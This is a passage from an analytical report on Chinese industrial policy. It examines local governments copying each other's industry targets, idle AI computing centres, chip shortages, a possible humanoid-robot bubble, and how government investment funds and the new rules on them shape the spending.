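The best evidence on copying comes from the older data. Fang and colleagues ranked cities by when they first targeted each industry. They compared years when a city had a policy for an industry with years when it did not, using company registrations for 2001–2020 and the tax records of more than a million firms for 2008–2020. Their estimates imply roughly these changes when a policy is in place.

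| | First city to target the industry | Last city |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | +7% | +5% |
| New capital registered | +15% | +2% |
| Average capital per new firm | +9% | −6% |
| Revenue of existing firms | +1% | −10% |
| Profit of existing firms | +2% | −6% |

Late cities attracted almost as many new firms as early ones (the gap in the first row is too small to be statistically reliable), but the new firms were smaller and existing firms did worse. On these estimates, the effect on revenue turns negative after about the first 27 cities and the effect on profit after about the first 70. The profit estimates may be too favorable because the calculation uses logarithms, which excludes firms that lost money.

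Fang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is overcapacity, as in the ten-city example. The other is that late cities chose and carried out policies less well. Early cities tended to target industries in which they were already relatively strong, but that tendency had almost disappeared among the last cities to join. Late cities also relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, put less money behind their policies and were less tolerant of mistakes.

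The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If late cities run their policies badly, Beijing could help them improve, but if the market is full, even a very well-run latecomer makes things worse. The data cannot settle this. The comparison of firms controls for lasting differences between them and for good and bad years in the whole economy, but not for booms and busts in each industry. Late cities usually join when the market is more crowded, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being a follower from the effect of timing. Fang and colleagues call their findings "only descriptive" because cities choose their policies for reasons that also affect the results.

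Another weakness of text analysis is that documents record what a government announced, which may differ from what it spent. The researchers checked the language models' answers against each other and by hand, but those checks don't address this problem. A city that published ten notices about robots and spent nothing would appear more enthusiastic than one that funded a factory with little publicity.

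### What industrial policy costs the country

In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated that favoured industries receive help worth about 4 percent of GDP a year through cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. They based the estimate on the accounts of listed companies and the national land registry.

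That figure is the cost to the government, and most of the money goes to companies rather than being lost. To estimate what the economy loses, the researchers used a model of misallocation. In such models, an economy produces most when an extra worker or machine would add the same value wherever it went. If a machine could add 100 yuan of value elsewhere but a subsidy draws it into a solar factory where it adds 80, the country is 20 yuan poorer, even if the factory makes a profit. Garcia-Macia and colleagues found that subsidies tend to cause too much production, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production back. Together these distortions lower China's total factor productivity, meaning how much it produces with the same workers and machines, by about 1.2 percent.

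This is awkward because Xi defined the slogan by a large rise in total factor productivity. But 1.2 percent is a modest loss for a country that had been growing at around 5 percent a year, and a government worried about American sanctions might accept that loss to have its own chip industry. A misallocation model does not count that kind of security, and it is poorly suited to counting the skills that companies build over many years and pass on to others, which are the usual argument for subsidising a new industry.

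The estimate covers industrial policy at every level of government, so it does not isolate the loss from cities copying each other. In a column reprinted by NewsDay, the IMF economists cite Fang and colleagues in naming duplication among competing local governments as one source of the cost, but they do not quantify it.

### The case for local rivalry

Defenders of the system reply that wasteful competition between localities is how China got some of its strongest industries. Their best example is batteries. China had 85 percent of the world's capacity to make battery cells in 2023, according to MERICS. The Chinese companies CATL and BYD together held 55 percent of the world market for electric-car batteries in 2024. The removal of electric cars from the national list also supports the defenders' case, since it suggests that the state can help an industry grow and then withdraw its support.

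Research on local policy partly supports them. Fang and colleagues found that cities, especially richer ones, try new policy tools first, and that other cities and higher levels of government adopt them later. The first cities to back an industry also got more investment, and their firms did better. If Beijing had allowed only a few cities to try, it might easily have picked the wrong ones.

Batteries are also an example chosen after the industry had succeeded, and market share is a poor measure of success when companies win it by selling too cheaply. The 85 percent figure could be the same even if a third of the factories stood idle. CATL's success also does not show that local rivalry was the cause, because national subsidies and a huge home market helped as well.

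The argument is stronger against central direction than in favour of copying. Luo and colleagues compared the harm from rivalry between officials with the harm from central control, and concluded that the economic costs of centralising had "significantly outweighed its benefits". On that evidence, Beijing would do better to name fewer favoured industries than to keep the list and warn against following it.

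## Surplus and shortage in AI computing, chips and robots, 2023–2026

Many cities followed Beijing into AI computing. In 2026 many local AI data centres stood mostly idle, yet China's leading AI companies ran short of computing power and rented it in Southeast Asia. The best AI chips were also scarce. The number of humanoid robot makers was growing rapidly before anyone knew how many robots customers would buy.

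An intelligent computing centre (智算中心) is a data centre that trains and runs AI models. Its servers hold accelerator cards, which are circuit boards that each carry an AI chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Chinese officials state the capacity of these centres in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

### How many centres China built

The boom began in 2022 with "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (东数西算), Beijing's project to build data centres for eastern cities in western regions, where energy is cheap. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). The state had invested another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west.

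Announced totals were much larger. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts 128 projects from the first quarter of 2025 at more than 430 billion yuan. These totals are planned spending, as HSMC's 128 billion yuan was. The procurement figures are probably a better guide to what governments spent, though they exclude companies' own spending.

Another Huxiu article, *全国500座智算中心* (2026), counts 458 tenders for intelligent computing projects in 2024. One county in Shandong, Dong'e, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. By June 2026 China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to figures that the article credits to the National Data Administration. (The industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by mid-2025, but that count includes ordinary data centres.)

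Some local governments reconsidered projects. Reuters found more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023, and took this as a sign of growing concern about returns. Nobody seems to have published a count since.

Capacity kept growing despite the cancellations. The National Data Administration put it at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 (Zhao 赵竹青, 2026, *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*) and 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026 (Gao and Xiang 高亢, 向定杰, 2026, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*). Capacity therefore rose 54 percent in seven months, and customers' use of computing had to rise by the same percentage to keep the utilisation rate from falling.

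More than 85 percent of the July capacity was in eight national hubs and three special zones that plan computing and electricity together. The hubs cover large regions and include many local projects, but county ventures like the one in Dong'e probably account for a small part of the national total, even if they are numerous.

### What "30 percent utilisation" means

Press reports and officials have given figures for idle capacity that seem impossible to reconcile. In October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a report by the State Information Centre, a body affiliated with the NDRC, which put use of ordinary processors, not AI chips, in privately held servers below 5 percent. In 2026 a JPMorgan report mentioned an estimate that up to 80 percent of China's data centres might be idle. In *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), the Shanghai news site Guancha objected that this estimate counts AI centres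 together with web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers.

Guancha lists five things that people in the industry call utilisation:

- whether the racks contain equipment
- whether the machines stay switched on
- how hard the chips work while they are on
- how much of the work in a training run is useful, after waiting and breakdowns
- whether the centre has paying customers

The best-known figures use different measures.

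| Figure | Period | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | mid-2025 | Four Reuters sources | Use of computing centres, with no stated method |
| 36.8% | 2025 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Hours of card time used, as a share of hours supplied |
| About 30% | 2025 | AI research institute of Inspur, a server maker | Average use of computing in intelligent computing centres |
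| Below 30% | 2026 | Zhang Jin, Tencent Cloud | Output of the chips, as a share of their rated speed |
| 71.4% | June 2026 | Industry ministry | Use of racks in all computing facilities |

Zhang, who manages Tencent Cloud's solutions business, explained the calculation at a conference in Shanghai. Chips in Chinese centres run at about 60 percent of their rated speed on average and are busy about half the time. Multiplying the two gives 30 percent. By this formula, a centre that sold every hour of every card would still reach only 60 percent. On Zhang's numbers, about half of the capacity lacks work, and about another 20 percent is lost because chips run below their rated speed. Huxiu's July article therefore overstates the idle share when it concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing buys capacity that sits idle.

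The 36.8 percent figure is clearer but may leave out much of the industry. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, counted about 3.8 billion card-hours supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. One card running all year provides 8,760 hours, so that supply equals roughly 434,000 cards running all year. But Zhao reports that China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards each by the end of that year, or at least 420,000 cards, not counting hundreds of smaller centres. Even if some clusters opened late in the year, CAICT's total looks too small for the whole country. It probably excludes many cards that big technology companies run for themselves. Those cards tend to be the busiest, so the national rate was probably higher than 36.8 percent.

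The figure is also a measurement for 2025, though two later articles repeat it next to counts from June 2026. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo 郭进, 2026) is an October commentary by a Shanghai academic. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a November article in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, describes the figure as the present rate.

Guo contrasts it with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North American data centres. But vacancy measures how much space is unleased, not how heavily the chips in leased space are used. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026) reported the nearest Chinese equivalent, the ministry's rack figure, which implies that about 29 percent of racks were unused. The gap between the two countries is still large, but much smaller than Guo's comparison suggests.

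Each of these measures has flaws, but all except the rack figure suggest that at least half of the card time on offer in 2025 went unused.

### Why some centres are full and others empty

Guo's breakdown by size shows how uneven the surplus is.

| Size of centre | How much customers use it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 cards or more | Racks generally over 70% full, servers 25–40% in use |
| About 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60–85% in use, with high profits |
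| About 1,000 cards, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% in use, with lasting losses |
| Under 500 cards | A price war in which most lose money |

Server use is rather low in the largest clusters, even though many have long-term contracts. Customers generally pay for reserved cards whether or not they use them, so part of this idle time is already sold. An idle card in a small local centre is more likely to have no customer.

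Profits and idle capacity vary by type of owner. The three state telecoms companies hold 28 percent of the market and are profitable overall. Cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent hold 25 percent and are moving into profit. Specialist computing firms hold 22 percent and range from very profitable to heavily loss-making. According to Guo, most of the idle capacity belongs to weaker specialist firms and to platforms owned by local governments.

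The type of chip is probably the most important reason. Guo writes that centres with cards from Nvidia, the American market leader, or from Huawei's Ascend line have more customers than they can serve, while most centres with lesser brands stand idle. Some high-end cards still hold 70 percent of their original price after five years, which suggests that good computing is scarce. Developers have written much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a model to another chip takes time and money and may fail. Huawei has built a fairly complete set of its own software, but the smaller Chinese brands have not.

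A centre's equipment also has to work together, because training a large model spreads the work over many cards that constantly exchange results. Guancha argues that 1,000 cards with poor connections and crude scheduling may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. Local governments nevertheless publicise their investment, the number of racks and cards, and theoretical peak speed, which they can increase by spending more.

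Some computing capacity is also too far from its users. According to Guo, the west has 32.6 percent of AI computing capacity but only about 11 percent of demand, while the east has 55.9 percent of capacity and 74 percent of demand. Signals between Shanghai and some regions take as long as 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for uses such as self-driving cars. The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project aimed for a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many remote centres had missed that target.

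But distance cannot explain most of the idle cards. If customers used 36.8 percent of national capacity and three quarters of that use came from the east, eastern centres could have handled all of it with about half their capacity. The east must therefore have idle cards too. Meanwhile, Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that has cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing, has attracted many large technology companies. Its data centres had 12.5 gigawatts of capacity running or planned by June 2026. Huxiu calls this a tenfold expansion from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025, but the earlier figure covers only centres already running, so the real growth was smaller.

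Demand also changed while the centres were being built. In 2023 and 2024 cities expected many companies to train large models from scratch, but most businesses wanted to adapt an existing model or just run one (inference), as the Huxiu edition of Guancha's article explains. Inference favours low-cost computing close to users. A centre takes two or three years to build, Guo writes, so one that a city approved for training in 2023 could open after demand had changed. Powerful training clusters are still scarce in the east, so this change does not mean that China has too much training capacity.

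Poor management accounts for some of the rest. *Economic Daily* describes a centre whose staff did not know the underlying software well. After engineers from the chips' manufacturer tuned the system, utilisation rose above 80 percent. Good operators can evidently raise utilisation at some idle centres, but they can do less for projects that never had a clear customer. The newspaper says many projects had none when officials approved them.

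### What export controls do to demand

American export controls limit the AI chips that companies can sell to China. They make good computing scarcer and have pushed local centres towards Chinese chips that many customers avoid. Chinese engineers partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Guo says this can match leading foreign performance but needs several times the floor space and number of servers, which raises rent and electricity bills.

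Some demand has moved abroad. Computing investment in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, a third of it with Chinese backing, according to Huxiu's September article. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than $2.1 billion. Alibaba and Tencent are investing in other Southeast Asian countries. Not all of this is a loss to Chinese data centres, because a company with customers in Indonesia may want servers nearby anyway.

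The export controls kept centres from buying the best Nvidia cards, but they do not account for every empty building, because some cities built centres without knowing who would use them.

### Whether demand caught up in 2026

Demand for AI in China has grown rapidly. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day by March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the cards in the company's cloud servers were idle. *Economic Daily* reports that one leading model company stopped taking new subscribers because it had nearly reached the limit of its computing capacity. According to Huxiu's July article, leading computing platforms run at 90 to 95 percent of capacity and have orders into 2028.

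Supply grew quickly too, perhaps faster than sales. The industry ministry reported that AI computing capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130.1 percent and China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95 percent. Both are successful sellers, so the average computing centre probably did worse. Comparing capacity with revenue is rough, because falling prices would hold back revenue even if customers used far more computing. Token counts also measure demand for cards only indirectly, since better software lets the same card process more text.

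Guo cites a market estimate that China will need 2,576.5 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026, against 2,185 available at the end of June, and describes the gap as about 17 percent. The shortage is probably larger, because the demand estimate covers only high-end computing, while the 2,185 includes weak and badly connected cards that customers already refuse.

By late 2026, growing demand had probably filled nearly all the well-run centres that had good chips, but many others still had unused capacity. Local centres with unpopular chips have real overcapacity. At centres with usable chips but bad management or poor connections, the surplus looks more like a temporary mismatch. Both groups may find it harder to attract customers over time, because chipmakers release a new generation about every 12 months, and after three years of waiting, a centre may have chips that customers no longer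 want.

### The plan to pool idle computing

Beijing's main remedy is to connect scattered centres and sell their spare computing through a common system. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the industry ministry was working on this with the three state telecoms companies. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, presented a target of linking public computing nationwide under common standards by 2028. Chen said customers would specify how much computing and network capacity they need, without having to consider which chips are used.

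The government has made more progress on monitoring idle capacity than on selling it. A trial network started in 2025, and by the end of July 2026 a national platform for monitoring and scheduling covered 1,450 of the country's 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59 percent. The centres it monitors have not necessarily sold any capacity through it. A separate system of connection points had linked 578 pools of computing across all 31 provinces by October, according to Guo.

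Pooling should suit work that can wait, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight in Gansu for a company in Shanghai. It could also help small firms that need a few cards for a few hours. It is less likely to rescue centres with unpopular chips, because efficiency drops sharply when a job runs across different makes of chip. *Economic Daily* adds that centres with different owners lack a trusted way to measure shared use and settle payments.

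Beijing has also tried to prevent new surpluses. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agency wanted to require new projects to have a purchase agreement for their computing and a minimum utilisation rate. The purchase agreement is the stronger safeguard because officials can check it before construction starts, although a city could still get a company it owns to sign one. *Economic Daily* recommended much the same in November 2026, which suggests that the practice was still far from universal. The newspaper also proposed giving vouchers to users of computing rather than subsidies to builders.

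China is limiting the construction of computing infrastructure while also promoting it nationally. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes a plan for 2021–2023 that already set goals for both capacity and utilisation. Capacity has since grown far beyond the plan's goal of 200 EFLOPS, but low use is still a problem. The central government now lists the computing network among six national infrastructure networks. On 28 October 2026, the state broadcaster reported in *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* that Qingyang, a computing hub in Gansu, was still building data centres.

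### Chips

Advanced AI chips are the clearest case of shortage. According to Huxiu's September article, SMIC's most advanced production lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, but demand for Chinese-made AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. That leaves a shortfall of nearly 40 percent. Export controls add to this demand because companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best cards turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

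Overbuilding may also inflate the shortage of AI chips. The nearly 400 centres under construction or planned all need chips, including those that will struggle to find customers, so chip orders may exceed what users will need. If Beijing stopped the weakest projects, the shortage would probably ease a little.

There is less evidence on other chips, including memory chips, which AI servers need in large numbers, and mature chips, which have older, larger circuits and do simpler jobs in products such as cars and household appliances. In the first half of 2026 China made 279.8 billion chips of all kinds, 23.1 percent more than a year earlier. Sun Liang (孙靓, 2026), writing in the statistics bureau's newspaper, attributes the growth to soaring demand for advanced computing chips and memory.

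Chip exports grew much faster, by 88.7 percent in yuan. If manufacturers had exported the same share of their output at the same average price, exports would have risen by only about 23 percent, so they must have sold a larger share abroad, earned more per chip, or both. Higher earnings per chip would fit a strong market for memory. A larger share sold abroad might mean that they were exporting mature chips they could not sell at home.

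National totals cannot show whether a particular type of chip was in surplus, because they count a simple washing machine chip the same as an AI processor. There is no sign in them of a general glut, and memory was probably in short supply or close to it. Whether there was a surplus of mature chips remains unclear, since only prices and factory utilisation for those chips would show it.

A glut could still come later. Of 293 prefecture-level cities, 113 named chips in their plans for 2026–2030 and 119 named AI, according to the research institute of the business newspaper Yicai. Nearly all provincial plans named both, so most cities did not simply copy both priorities, at least on paper. But far fewer than 113 cities have the engineers and suppliers to make chips. Many more cities, 257, named aviation and the low-altitude economy.

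### Humanoid robots

On 27 November 2025 NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, which more than 150 Chinese companies were making. Bloomberg's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern. According to McNamee's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector*, Li was worried that "highly similar" products would flood the market and squeeze out research. The NDRC promised technical standards, a system for evaluating robots, and better ways for companies to enter and leave the industry. It also promised more policy support, which may well have attracted more companies.

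AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) reported that the American bank Goldman Sachs had recently warned of a more direct sign of overcapacity: companies were expanding production quickly without actual orders.

The industry kept growing after the warning. By July 2026, the industry ministry counted more than 230 companies that had launched over 400 models, more than half of the world's total. The ministry may define the industry more broadly than the NDRC did, but the number of makers seems unlikely to have fallen. According to TMTPost's *人形机器人的2026，产量狂欢与落地迷思*, a ministry official said that output could pass 100,000 robots in 2026, up from about 20,000 in 2025.

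Fivefold growth in output may not reflect strong demand, because the figures do not show who bought the robots or whether they did useful work. In August 2026 industry executives said that humanoids still struggled with tasks that needed intuition or departed from a programmed routine, according to *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that companies can now build the robots in large numbers but have yet to show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify mass production.

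The NDRC repeated its warning on 28 August 2026, six weeks before the October guidelines. Yicai Global's *China's Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) reports that Li Chao told companies to avoid blind expansion. Cheng's *China urges pragmatism over hype in rapidly expanding humanoid robotics market* (2026) reports that the NDRC also told governments to build on local resources and industrial strengths.

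Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026) found at least 29 robotics companies that had gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025. That is a modest number for such a crowded field, especially as it includes makers of other kinds of robot. Most of the failed companies had raised several rounds of funding from well-known investors, and one reportedly collapsed eight months after its founding.

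It is too early to say that robot makers have overcapacity, as the weaker computing centres do. Production has run ahead of proven demand, but better software could make the robots useful within a few years. If that takes longer, more than 200 companies will be competing for few customers. According to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027* (2026), the head of the research firm GGII expects the industry's first major shake-out in 2027 because companies are short of both funding and sales.

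## Where the money came from and where it ran short, 2023–2026

China's young technology companies raised most of their money from the state. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the data provider Zerone on private equity, meaning stakes in mostly unlisted companies. State-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Western venture capital and wealthy Chinese investors were pulling back at the time, so the state's share would have risen even if it had invested no more than before.

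The top of this system had plenty of money, but many of the cities that were supposed to build the new industries had much less.

### National funds, insurers and banks

The central government's largest new commitment to chips was the third phase of the Big Fund, registered on 24 May 2024. Its capital is 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases together, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024). TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists the finance ministry's stake as 17.44 percent and that of an arm of the China Development Bank as 10.47 percent, or about 60 billion and 36 billion yuan. State-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold stakes, according to Fortune (2024), so even the national chip fund relies partly on local money.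 Shareholders can pay in registered capital over several years, and not all of it reached chipmakers in 2024.

A national venture capital fund followed in 2025. According to the NDRC's annual report to the legislature, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), the fund set up three regional funds for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong–Hong Kong coast. These have begun investing in AI, biomedicine and new forms of energy. The three regions already contain much of China's technology industry, so the new money probably did little for cities in the interior.

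Insurers and large companies also provided money. In July 2026 the state-owned insurer China Life was planning a $737 million chip fund (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). Chen reports that Xi urged financial firms that month to back small companies early, wait patiently for returns and favour "hard technology", meaning fields such as chips and AI, where a product can take years of research.

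Banks also had money to lend. In 2025 the central government sold 500 billion yuan of special bonds to strengthen the capital of large state banks, and the average interest rate on new company loans fell by 0.41 percentage points. But a start-up with no profits and few assets is a poor candidate for a loan at any interest rate. In June 2026 the National Audit Office named four banks whose technology finance products did not match their name, according to a headline in Caixin's Chinese edition. A broker's summary of the office's annual report, published in 中财网's *审计报告5大变化 政策主动信号明确* (2026), describes such products as praised more than used. Cheap credit was therefore more useful to established chipmakers and data centre builders than to new AI companies.

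*A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the largest figure for AI, a planned $295 billion national network of data centres that would run mostly on Chinese chips. That is about 2 trillion yuan at the exchange rate of the time, some 80 times what Reuters found the state had invested in computing centres in 2024. SMIC's limited output of advanced chips could hold the plan back more than a lack of money.

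The main totals measure such different things that adding them up would be meaningless.

| Source of money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | Capital that shareholders promised in 2024, for chips |
| Government investment funds | About 4.5 trillion yuan | Money under management in mid-2024, in all industries |
| New special bonds of local governments | 4.4 trillion yuan | Borrowing in 2025, for all kinds of project |
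| Six infrastructure networks and other key areas | Over 7 trillion yuan | Investment planned for 2026; computing is one of the six networks |
| National AI data centre network | About 2 trillion yuan | A reported plan |

### How a government investment fund works

Local governments hold their stakes in technology companies mostly through government investment funds. In *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, Yang (杨皖玉, 2025) reports that China had more than 2,000 of these funds in June 2024, managing about 4.5 trillion yuan. By another count, their target size at the end of 2023 was 12.19 trillion yuan. The two counts may not cover exactly the same funds, but the gap suggests that governments announced far more money than they raised, much as HSMC's backers did.

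In Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, for example, the initial money is public. Under the city's fund rules of September 2024, the finance bureau makes all its investments in equity funds through a single parent fund. The bureau can draw on three municipal budgets: the general budget, the budget for profits from state companies, and the "government fund" budget, which receives income from land sales. It can also invest leftover public money and money it used to give as grants. Outside investors may then add their own money.

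A parent fund usually passes its money to smaller funds (sub-funds), which choose the companies. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a sub-fund and other investors put in 800 million. The city wants jobs and tax revenue, so it sets a reinvestment requirement (返投) that the sub-fund invest at least 1.5 times the city's contribution, or 300 million yuan, in local companies. If the city has only 100 million yuan's worth of promising start-ups, the sub-fund's manager can put the remaining 200 million into weak local companies or persuade a company from elsewhere to open a branch. The second choice turns the fund into a tool for attracting investment to the city. When many cities do this, one robot maker may end up with several half-used plants because each was a condition for an investment.

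In June 2026, a group of investors led by the memory-chip maker CXMT created a private equity fund of 3.91 billion yuan. *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) describes the fund as a response to American export controls. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* gives the investors' shares, from which the amounts can be calculated. Ownership is often harder to trace than in this example.

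| Investor | Share | Amount, million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate of CXMT | 30% | 1,173 |
| Dongguan Trust, a finance company in Guangdong | 29.4% | 1,150 |
| Fund of the Shanghai city government | 20% | 782 |
| Affiliate of Alibaba | 10.2% | 399 |
| AMEC, a maker of chip equipment | 7.7% | 301 |

Only the Shanghai stake is plainly public money, but CXMT has state investors, so some of its 1,173 million yuan also belongs indirectly to governments. Chinese rules call all money from outside the government budget "social capital" (社会资本), which CSET's translators note includes money from state-owned companies and banks. A city can therefore report that its fund attracted a lot of social capital even if no private investor took part. *Financing Technological Innovation in China* (Li and Ban, 2025) describes joint ownership by many state bodies as a distinctive feature of Chinese funds, compared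 with government venture capital in Europe or South Korea.

### Why officials fear losses, and founders end up with them

Venture capital works only if investors accept that most companies will fail. Suppose a fund invests 10 million yuan in each of ten start-ups. If seven fail completely, two return 20 million each, and one returns 100 million, the fund turns 100 million yuan into 140 million. But an official who ran that fund with state money would have to explain seven losses if superiors or auditors judged each project separately.

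One way to avoid that is a buy-back clause, which is common in Chinese venture capital. Suppose a fund pays 20 million yuan for a stake in a start-up, and the founder promises to buy it back at the original price plus 8 percent a year if the company has not listed its shares within five years. If the company misses the deadline, the founder owes about 29 million yuan. The fund has in effect made a loan that also gives it a share of the profit if the company does well. A founder facing such a debt has good reason to avoid difficult research. The clause also protects public money poorly, since a founder whose company has failed can rarely pay.

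Funds want these clauses more when they have few other ways to get their money back. A fund can exit, or sell its stake, when the company lists or when another company or investor buys it. If listings slow, many funds reach the end of their terms holding shares they can't sell for the price they paid. KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* lists short evaluation periods and a lack of exit routes among these funds' lasting problems. Together, these problems push managers towards safe companies close to listing, which need public money least.

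### The State Council's rules of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) published the first national guidance on how government investment funds should operate. It was meant to correct both recklessness and excessive caution.

To curb recklessness, it barred governments from setting up funds for the purpose of attracting investment. It encouraged them to lower or drop reinvestment requirements and lift restrictions on where funds and managers register. In principle, one government may not run duplicate funds for the same industry. County governments must strictly limit new funds, and a county with enough money and a suitable industrial base needs approval from a higher-level government to set one up. Local governments may not borrow illegally to pay their contributions or force state companies and banks to pay for them.

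The General Office also changed managers' fees, which should now generally be based on the money that investors have paid in or that the fund has invested. This removes one reward for announcing a huge fund and then raising only part of the money.

To counter caution, it told officials to tolerate normal investment risks and not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It said managers who had done their checks and followed the rules should be able to avoid liability. It also encouraged funds that buy stakes from other funds, so that early investors can sell before a company lists.

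The ban on funds set up to attract investment is the most important of these provisions and the easiest to get around. A city can say that its fund supports AI research and then quietly prefer companies that promise to open an office there. The guidance only encourages cities to reduce reinvestment requirements. Mayors still gain more from a local factory than from a profit made in another province, so many cities will probably keep the requirements in some form.

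### The NDRC's rules on where funds may invest

On 12 January 2026, the NDRC and three ministries issued trial rules on how government investment funds are planned and where they invest. Zhu (2026), in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*, says the rules are meant to prevent waste and similar investments in different regions. They ban investment in industries that the national catalogue restricts or is phasing out. Even in industries that the catalogue encourages, funds must assess projects more carefully to prevent blind imitation, sudden rushes of investment and low-quality duplication.

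Each province must now draw up a list of industries for its funds, file it with the NDRC and change it at most once a year. Funds that do not fit, or that clearly overlap with others in the same place, must adjust and close in an orderly way when their terms end. The rules also forbid funds from guaranteeing companies' debts or adding to local governments' hidden debt through loans disguised as equity. Hidden debt is borrowing that a government will probably have to repay but does not record as its own. The ban would cover a clause that obliges a city to buy back other investors' stakes, but probably not one that obliges a founder to repay the city, because that does not add to the government's debt.

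The NDRC issued a scoring system on the same day. One indicator concerns the efficient use of production capacity, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. GMT8 Press' *Vigorously prevent local governments from subsidizing overcapacity areas through government investment funds* (2025) reported that an earlier draft was more direct about the reason, which was to stop local governments from subsidising overcapacity indirectly through their funds. Zhu reports that the scores affect a fund's budget, its renewal and the assessment of its managers. These consequences give the NDRC more influence than its warning about chip projects at its 2020 press conference did.

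The provincial lists could easily repeat the problem they are meant to solve. They limit duplication within a province, but all 31 provinces already name AI as a priority, and the rules let them all list it. Much therefore depends on whether the NDRC objects when it receives the lists, and it may not, because provinces only have to file them for the record.

Some local governments have extended the controls. Chongqing's rules of February 2026 cover funds set up by state-owned companies as well as those financed from the budget, which makes it harder for a district to avoid the controls by moving a fund into a company it owns. In March the NDRC told the legislature that it had effectively curbed the chaos in local investment attraction. But three months later the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that the State Council's General Office had ordered strict control of new government investment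 funds, which local governments evidently still wanted to create.

### Why many cities had less to spend

Weak public revenue partly explains this eagerness, but also limited it. General budget revenue fell 1.7 percent in 2025, according to People's Daily (2026). The finance ministry's *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026) attributes the weak revenue to upheaval in world trade, low prices and the property market.

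That national figure is misleading about local finances. Central revenue fell 6.5 percent, so the general revenue that local governments collected must have risen by a little over 2 percent. Their trouble came mostly from land-sale income, which belongs to the separate government fund budget and shrank sharply after the property slump began in 2021. It had been cities' most flexible money. Some of it paid for roads and factory shells, and land values supported borrowing by local financing vehicles. In a city with rules like Baotou's, poor land sales also reduce one of the three budgets that supply the investment fund.

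Local governments could instead borrow more openly through special bonds, which they are meant to repay from the income of the projects the bonds finance. The quota for new special bonds was 3.9 trillion yuan in 2024, according to the National Audit Office's *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2025), and rose to 4.4 trillion in 2025. Beijing also allowed local governments to use more of this money as a project's own capital, which lets the project borrow more. These bonds suit a toll road better than a computing centre without customers, which has no income to repay them.

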